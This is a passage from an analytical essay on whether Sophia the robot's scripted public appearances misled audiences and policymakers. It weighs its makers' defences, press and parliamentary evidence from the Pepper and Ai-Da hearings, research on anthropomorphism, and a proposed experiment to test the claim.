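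Goertzel was prouder of the engineering. Sophia combined dialogue with face tracking, emotion recognition and movements generated by neural networks, and he called this integration of perception, action and dialogue "absolutely cutting-edge". He did not claim that it was AGI, only that it was hard to get working. Quartz reported that Andrew Spielberg, a doctoral student at MIT, thought Sophia's biggest contribution was probably to have so many humanlike components working together, though others had done each of them better. Experts who had read the robot's published code agreed that "a chatbot with a face" was the best description. Goertzel told Quartz that real AI research was "mixed up with a lot of theatrically-oriented stuff".

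LeCun's attack annoyed Goertzel because Facebook's AI was also narrow, meaning that each system could do only one kind of task. Goertzel saw no reason to call Facebook's narrow AI real and Sophia's fake. He has a point about the software, but LeCun was complaining about how Sophia's makers presented it. Facebook had not put its algorithms in a robot with a human face and had it speak at the United Nations. Goertzel also attributed the criticism to jealousy and brought up Russian propaganda on Facebook, but neither is relevant to whether Sophia misled people.

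He told The Verge that for most of his career, people had thought human-level AI was hopeless. If he explained how his logic engine pruned its inference trees, they had no idea what he was talking about, but if he showed them "a beautiful smiling robot face", they got the feeling that AGI might be near. He guessed that half the public now thought it had already arrived. They were wrong, but because he expected AGI within five to ten years, he considered this "a smaller error than thinking we'll never get there". He said the attention also had an obvious benefit, since it helped a small company compete with Silicon Valley for money and talent.

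Goertzel had a stake in this belief, because he and Hanson had founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI programs that stood to gain if investors thought AGI was close. But he had also been working on AGI for about thirty years, and there is no reason to think he was insincere.

### Hanson's defence

Hanson caused the company more trouble than Goertzel did, mainly by calling Sophia "basically alive" on *The Tonight Show*. Articles about the robot often quote the remark, but Quartz gives the whole exchange, which shows that Jimmy Fallon used the phrase first. Fallon asked whether that was what Hanson was saying, and Hanson answered, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." Agreeing with a comedian's joke is less serious than making a scientific claim, but Hanson didn't correct the impression before turning the robot round to chat. When The Verge asked Goertzel about the remark, he said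 that Hanson was a sculptor who wanted to make his sculptures come alive and always spoke from the heart.

Hanson describes Sophia as both art and research. In an interview with Jewell (2018) for the UN's intellectual property agency, he called humanoid robots "a new artistic medium" and Sophia "a bold R&D platform". Hanson Robotics' website, writing in the robot's voice, describes Sophia as in some ways a science fiction character and in other ways "real science". ITU's *Sophia the Robot* (2023), a biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, still uses almost the same words and calls Sophia the world's first robot citizen.

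Hanson told Riccio that if the company made Sophia only about today's robots, "she won't be able to deliver the truth". He wanted the character to be both real and "a work of aspirational fiction", to give people an idea of what robots might become.

Sophia's audience had to guess which parts were fiction, whereas a reader of a novel knows that all of it is invented. Describing Sophia as both art and research also makes the robot hard to criticise, because the company can call it art when an engineer finds the software weak and research when somebody calls it a puppet.

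Some of Hanson's claims are easy to check, such as his statement to Jewell in September 2018 that Sophia could deal a hand of baccarat in 18 seconds with over 99 per cent accuracy. His claim that the software gave the robot "rudimentary understanding" in conversation is much harder to assess. Goertzel similarly credits the chatbot with "a limited level of understanding", while LeCun said it had none. All three knew that it mostly selected prepared replies, so they may have disagreed more about the meaning of "understanding" than about the program, but a listener would hardly have taken the word to mean keyword matching.

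After the UN meeting of October 2017, Hanson also said in UN News' *A robot’s ‘father’ discusses progress in artificial intelligence* (2017) that Sophia could help in education, in factories and in search and rescue, and could comfort someone who was hurt. He was talking about the future, but a show robot's maker proposing serious work for it at the United Nations is close to what Sharkey feared. Eleven months later, by Hanson's account, Sophia could walk for up to two hours on "a smooth, flat surface", but search and rescue usually involves rougher ground.

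### Intention, disclosure and belief in AGI

LeCun's "scam" and Bryson's "fraud" both imply that somebody meant to deceive. So does the philosopher Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which lists Sophia among cases that were "clearly deceptive for public-relations purposes", though only as an example and without evidence about the purpose. Goertzel's answer, that Hanson is the most heartfelt person he knows, would be a reasonable defence against all three. It does not answer Sharkey's criticism, because Sharkey thinks a sincere maker can still be at fault if he should have foreseen the false belief. Goertzel had seen it by 2017, a year before Sharkey's article came out, when he told a reporter that many people overestimated Sophia and that this had its advantages.

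The two sides disagree less about disclosure than they seem to. Goertzel told journalists freely about the scripts, so he can hardly have considered them a secret. But this information reached readers of technology news and often not the people who watched Sophia on stage. Goertzel doubted that telling those audiences would change much. He told Business Insider that people want to treat the robot as a character even when they know it understands nothing. The photographer Giulio Di Sturco reacted in a similar way, telling National Geographic that Sophia was not human to him but that he still felt a connection. If Goertzel is right, the company could have disclosed its scripts at every event without spoiling the show, so it had little excuse not to. He may also be right that disclosure would not have stopped people from feeling that the robot understood them, in which case Bryson's first condition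 would be less effective than it seems.

The critics and Sophia's makers disagree most deeply about whether it is good to make people believe in AGI. Goertzel counted the belief as a benefit of the show, while Sharkey sees it as part of the harm. The Verge sided with the critics, answering that inspiring people by misleading them may be no more than "fantasy". AI has advanced so fast that Goertzel's optimism looks much less eccentric than it did in 2017, but he conflated beliefs about when AGI will come with beliefs about what Sophia could do. His optimism about AGI may turn out to be right, but Sophia's smiling face would still not be evidence for it. In October 2017, a diplomat could have guessed the date of AGI correctly and still been badly wrong about whether the robot at the UN was fit to search a collapsed building.

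## Evidence on whether the public and policymakers were misled

The charge that Sophia misled people combines three claims: that its makers and hosts presented it misleadingly, that audiences came to believe something false, and that policy changed as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because audiences may not believe a misleading presentation, and a politician may hold a false belief about robots without acting on it. There is plenty of evidence about presentation, much less about belief, and almost none that links Sophia to a policy. Goertzel had no survey to support his guess that half the public thought AGI had already arrived, and LeCun judged public belief from online comments.

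### Presentation in the press and on stage

*Threat or Trailblazer*, a thesis at Utrecht University, examines 111 English-language online news articles about Sophia, which its author collected by hand. It uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of the assumptions behind a text's wording, and LDA topic modelling, a statistical technique that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Various topics in the articles portrayed Sophia as more competent than it is, and the articles also contained traces of moral panic. The author concludes that "some news media" spread the company's misleading marketing further.

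A hand-picked collection can show that some articles were exaggerated, but not what share of all coverage those articles make up or how many readers believed them. The thesis also assumes that the company's marketing was misleading, and examines how far the press repeated it.

Single articles can be hard to classify. In *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia*, Edwards asked the robot how it learned things, and it replied by asking for opinions on "the Bitcoin bubble". Edwards reported this and compared Sophia to an 18th-century automaton, so attentive readers had fair warning. But Edwards also called such mistakes irrelevant beside the robot's progress and made allowances because Sophia was "only a few months old", although the robot had just given its age as one and had debuted in March 2016. Edwards seems to have accepted the writers' backstory about a young robot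 that was still learning, despite noticing its failures.

Institutions that booked Sophia were often less careful. Rhodes House, the Oxford home of the Rhodes scholarships, introduced it on an events page as "an accomplished speaker" that "holds natural conversations with you". The page says that Sophia is partly a science fiction character but doesn't mention any writers. It also puts the potential reach of the robot's press coverage at over ten billion readers, more than the world's population.

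The practice continued long after Sharkey's article. On 7 July 2023, the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, presented nine humanoid robots, including Sophia, to reporters at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. ITU (2023) had announced that the robots and their creators would be available for questions. Afterwards, ITU's *Working together for a better AI future* called it the first press conference at which robots met journalists for "spontaneous, unscripted questions and answers".

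Other accounts do not fit this description well. Newsday reported that the organisers did not specify how far people had scripted or programmed the answers. OODA Loop wrote that some of them were pre-programmed. A photo caption in Gulf Times (2023) describes the android Geminoid HI-2, a member of this "AI-enabled" panel, as "tele-operated". Some of the answers may well have been unscripted, since a remote operator can improvise and a language model could by 2023 compose a reply on the spot, but a reader of ITU's article could not tell which ones were.

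Sophia told reporters that humanoid robots could lead more effectively than people because they lack the biases and emotions that cloud decisions. IoT World Today used this claim as its headline, *Humanoid Robots Tell UN They Would Make Better World Leaders*. The article does not discuss who or what composed the answers, and only adds at the end that such robots "use different levels of technology". According to Newsday, the organisers had wanted to show robots' limitations as well as their capabilities.

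### Pepper and Ai-Da in the British Parliament

Parliamentary records are more useful for studying belief because they include the audience's replies. Two robots other than Sophia have appeared before committees at Westminster. The first was Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that Middlesex University uses in teaching and outreach. It appeared before the House of Commons Education Committee on 16 October 2018, a month before Sharkey's article. The committee's official record, *Fourth industrial revolution* (2018), lists Pepper as a witness, ahead of the four people on its panel. Pepper thanked the chair for inviting it to "give evidence" and answered five questions.

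Nobody said during the hearing that people had written the answers beforehand. Morgan reported in *Middlesex robot 'gives evidence' to MPs* (2018) that a committee spokesman had promised four days before the hearing that this would be "clear on the day". Tes did tell its readers, in *Pepper the robot takes MPs' questions* (2018), that the answers were pre-programmed and that Pepper's team had received the questions in advance. The MPs presumably knew this too, but people watching the broadcast had to work it out for themselves. One clue was Pepper's closing remark, which thanked the committee for "an interesting discussion" and was probably written before the hearing.

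The MPs don't seem to have been misled by Pepper. Lucy Powell joked that it was better than some ministers, and William Wragg asked whether such devices were more than a gimmick. After the robot's fifth answer, the committee put its questions to the people on the panel, and Tes thought two students had impressed the MPs much more than Pepper had. Martin Loomes, the Middlesex professor who accompanied the robot, offered the sort of correction Sophia's audiences rarely heard, warning that Pepper would fall over in a classroom with steps or carpet and that the network "almost certainly won't work".

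Tes wrongly reported after the hearing that Pepper was part of a research project on culturally aware robots for the care of older people. Pepper had said that the project included another robot like it, with different software. The mistake was easy to make, since Pepper added that the project would expand "my capabilities". The error is minor, but Sharkey's argument depends on a similar confusion, in which people draw conclusions about one machine from watching another.

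Four years later, on 11 October 2022, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Ai-Da, a robot artist with a woman's face, and its director, Aidan Meller. Ai-Da was introduced more carefully, according to the committee's record, *A creative future* (2022). The chair, Baroness Stowell, said that the robot was not a witness in its own right and that Meller was ultimately responsible for its statements. This partly met Bryson's conditions for sharing a stage with a robot. Meller explained that Ai-Da used a language model, and that he had asked for the questions in advance because the model gave better answers with more time.

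He did not say whether anyone had selected or edited those answers. Baroness Featherstone asked whether he was "the puppet master", and he said he was not. Fortune (2022), citing The Guardian, reported that the robot read out typing errors from a prepared script. In the official transcript, Ai-Da says it writes poetry with "neutral networks", which may be one of those errors.

The peers were more impressed than the MPs had been. Baroness Featherstone, who said she knew very little about the field, found the technology far more sophisticated than she had expected and was "partly terrified". She was right to expect rapid progress, so her alarm is not evidence of a false belief. Baroness Bull's reply to Ai-Da is more revealing, because a disclaimer that should have lowered her opinion of the robot seems to have raised it. Ai-Da had just told her that it was not alive and had no subjective experiences,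 and she replied that it had self-awareness "in a sense" because it had described its own deficiencies.

Meller corrected this impression later in the session. When Lord Young asked whether Ai-Da understood empathy, Meller answered that it "does not understand, full stop". He also called the robot "on some level" a deception, because it looks human. Lord Lipsey suggested "hype or reality?" as a title for the committee's report and said he had heard support for both. Baroness Bull's comment is therefore only a passing remark in a fairly sceptical discussion, but she made it after hearing that the answers were not live.

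### What audiences believed

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, cite a nationally representative British survey by Stephen Cave and colleagues, in which 85% of respondents had heard of AI. Of 622 people who described it, 261 mentioned computers doing things such as learning, deciding or thinking, while 155, a quarter, equated AI with robots. A famous robot like Sophia could plausibly shape what that quarter thinks of AI as a whole. But these figures don't show how capable people thought robots were, and science fiction had led the public to picture AI as a robot long before Sophia.

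Psychological research gives some reason to expect that people would overestimate a robot like Sophia. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people attribute minds to things. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched simple shapes move around a screen and described a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with more understanding than its mechanism justified, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues add that people may respond to a machine as if it had a mind even when they know they are talking to a machine. But people can respond this way without believing that the machine has a mind.

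An experiment published in July 2026 gives reason to doubt that a lifelike robot simply inflates people's opinion of it. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, had people talk and make decisions with Pepper, the same model that visited the Commons. The participants were 50 men, who each spent about two and a half hours with the robot, according to George Mason University. The conversations began smoothly, but Pepper then made mistakes, such as interrupting or pressing illogical suggestions. With some participants it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and with others it stood still. The researchers measured the men's stated trust in the robot, its influence on their decisions, their brain activity, and their salivary levels of oxytocin, a hormone best known for its part in social bonding.

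Trust fell when the robot made mistakes, whether or not it was expressive. With the expressive robot, oxytocin rose during the errors, and the men with more of it trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, interpret this as a sign of suspicion rather than affection. They write that errors reduced the robot's influence in both cases, while Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that the loss of trust affected people's behavior only when the robot was expressive. Both can be true if influence fell in both cases but was linked to trust only with the expressive robot.

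Pepper's charm did not stop people from losing trust in it once they had dealt with it themselves and seen it fail. Most of Sophia's audiences never had that experience. The experiment also measured trust in a partner rather than estimates of what a machine can do, and someone can be wary of a robot and still overestimate it. Hasan Ayaz, the senior author, told Drexel that the brain was treating the mistake "as a social event". If so, the men may have been judging Pepper by standards that make sense for people.

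None of this research compared what people thought a robot could do before and after they watched Sophia, so the claim that Sophia misled people depends on individual remarks and on evidence from other machines.

### Definitions of AI and electronic persons

Policymakers seem to picture AI as more humanlike than researchers do. Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in two rounds in 2019 and compared their answers with 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019. They used a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook that separates definitions of AI that compare machines with people from those that compare them with an ideal, such as correct reasoning or success at a given task.

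Of the 98 researchers in the first round, only 18 wrote a definition, and 72% of these used the ideal standard. In the second round, 65% of 86 researchers picked an example of that kind as the best definition. By contrast, 57% of the definitions in the policy documents emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the documents. Another 15 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

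Krafft and colleagues worry that lawmakers who think of AI as humanlike will neglect systems already in use, such as automated licence-plate readers. Sharkey fears almost the opposite, that people will give machines jobs they cannot do, but both problems could come from the same mistaken belief that AI is humanlike.

The study did not measure whether anyone who wrote the documents had seen Sophia, so it gives no reason to blame the robot for that picture. Some of the documents came from companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, which already knew what AI was. The comparison with humans is also much older than Sophia. Russell and Norvig based their scheme on eight textbooks from 1978 to 1993. About a third of the researchers in the second survey also preferred a human-type definition.

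The 2018 open letter on robot personhood seems closer to Sharkey's complaint. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that proposed a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. In April 2018, experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics wrote to the European Commission to oppose the idea. Gizmodo names Sharkey among 156 signatories from 14 countries, along with Raja Chatila, who co-wrote the 2026 review of anthropomorphism. By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018).

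The letter accuses the proposal's supporters of overestimating what even the most advanced robots can do. It also says that science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements" have distorted their picture of robots (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). So seven months before he wrote about Sophia in Forbes, Sharkey had publicly endorsed the idea that publicity about robots was misleading lawmakers.

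The passages of the letter that Gizmodo and Cuddy quote do not name Sophia. The phrase "sensational press announcements" may still refer to the robot, since the letter includes citizenship among the human rights that a robot person might hold, but the dates make this less likely. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* confirms that Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017, eight months before Sophia's appearances at the UN and in Riyadh. A member could, however, have seen the robot on *60 Minutes* in October 2016.

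The letter's signatories also wanted to defeat the proposal, and their claim about what had distorted its supporters' view of robots is an inference. The resolution's legal purpose was to settle who pays when a self-learning machine causes damage. Gizmodo compares the proposed status to that of a corporation, which the law treats as a person for practical reasons. A lawmaker could support that status while having an accurate idea of what robots can do.

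### A study that could settle the matter

A randomised experiment could test the claim about belief fairly cheaply. One group would watch a recording of one of Sophia's scripted appearances as the original audience saw it. A second group would watch the same recording after being told who wrote the lines, a third would hear a human presenter speak the same words, and a control group would watch an unrelated film. Everyone would then answer factual questions, such as whether the robot composed a particular reply and whether it could have answered a question that nobody had sent in advance. Some questions should concern a different machine, such as a program that marks exams, to test whether a false impression of Sophia spreads to AI in general.

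About 400 people in each group would give researchers a good chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 40% to 50%. The groups should include enough officials or parliamentary staff to analyze separately, since Sharkey's argument is partly about policymakers. The researchers should repeat the questions some months later, because an impression that fades within a week is unlikely to affect a law. If people who saw the ordinary performance did no worse than the control group, the result would undercut the first step of Sharkey's argument, that the performance misleads people. If they did worse and the statement about the writers made no difference, this would suggest that the disclosure Bryson demands is not enough to prevent the misunderstanding.

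Participants could also make a mock decision, such as whether to buy a robot for a nursery, given a fixed list of its abilities. To show that Sophia influenced a real decision, researchers would have to trace one through drafts, briefing papers and interviews. They would need to find that the people responsible had seen the robot before making up their minds, and that its performance, rather than a lobbyist or a legal argument, had changed the text.

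The experiment could exaggerate how easily Sophia misled people in 2017, and adding participants would not fix this. People in 2026 are used to chatbots that compose their own replies, so they may assume that Sophia did too. For the diplomats who met the robot at the UN in October 2017, the papers they wrote at the time would be better evidence.
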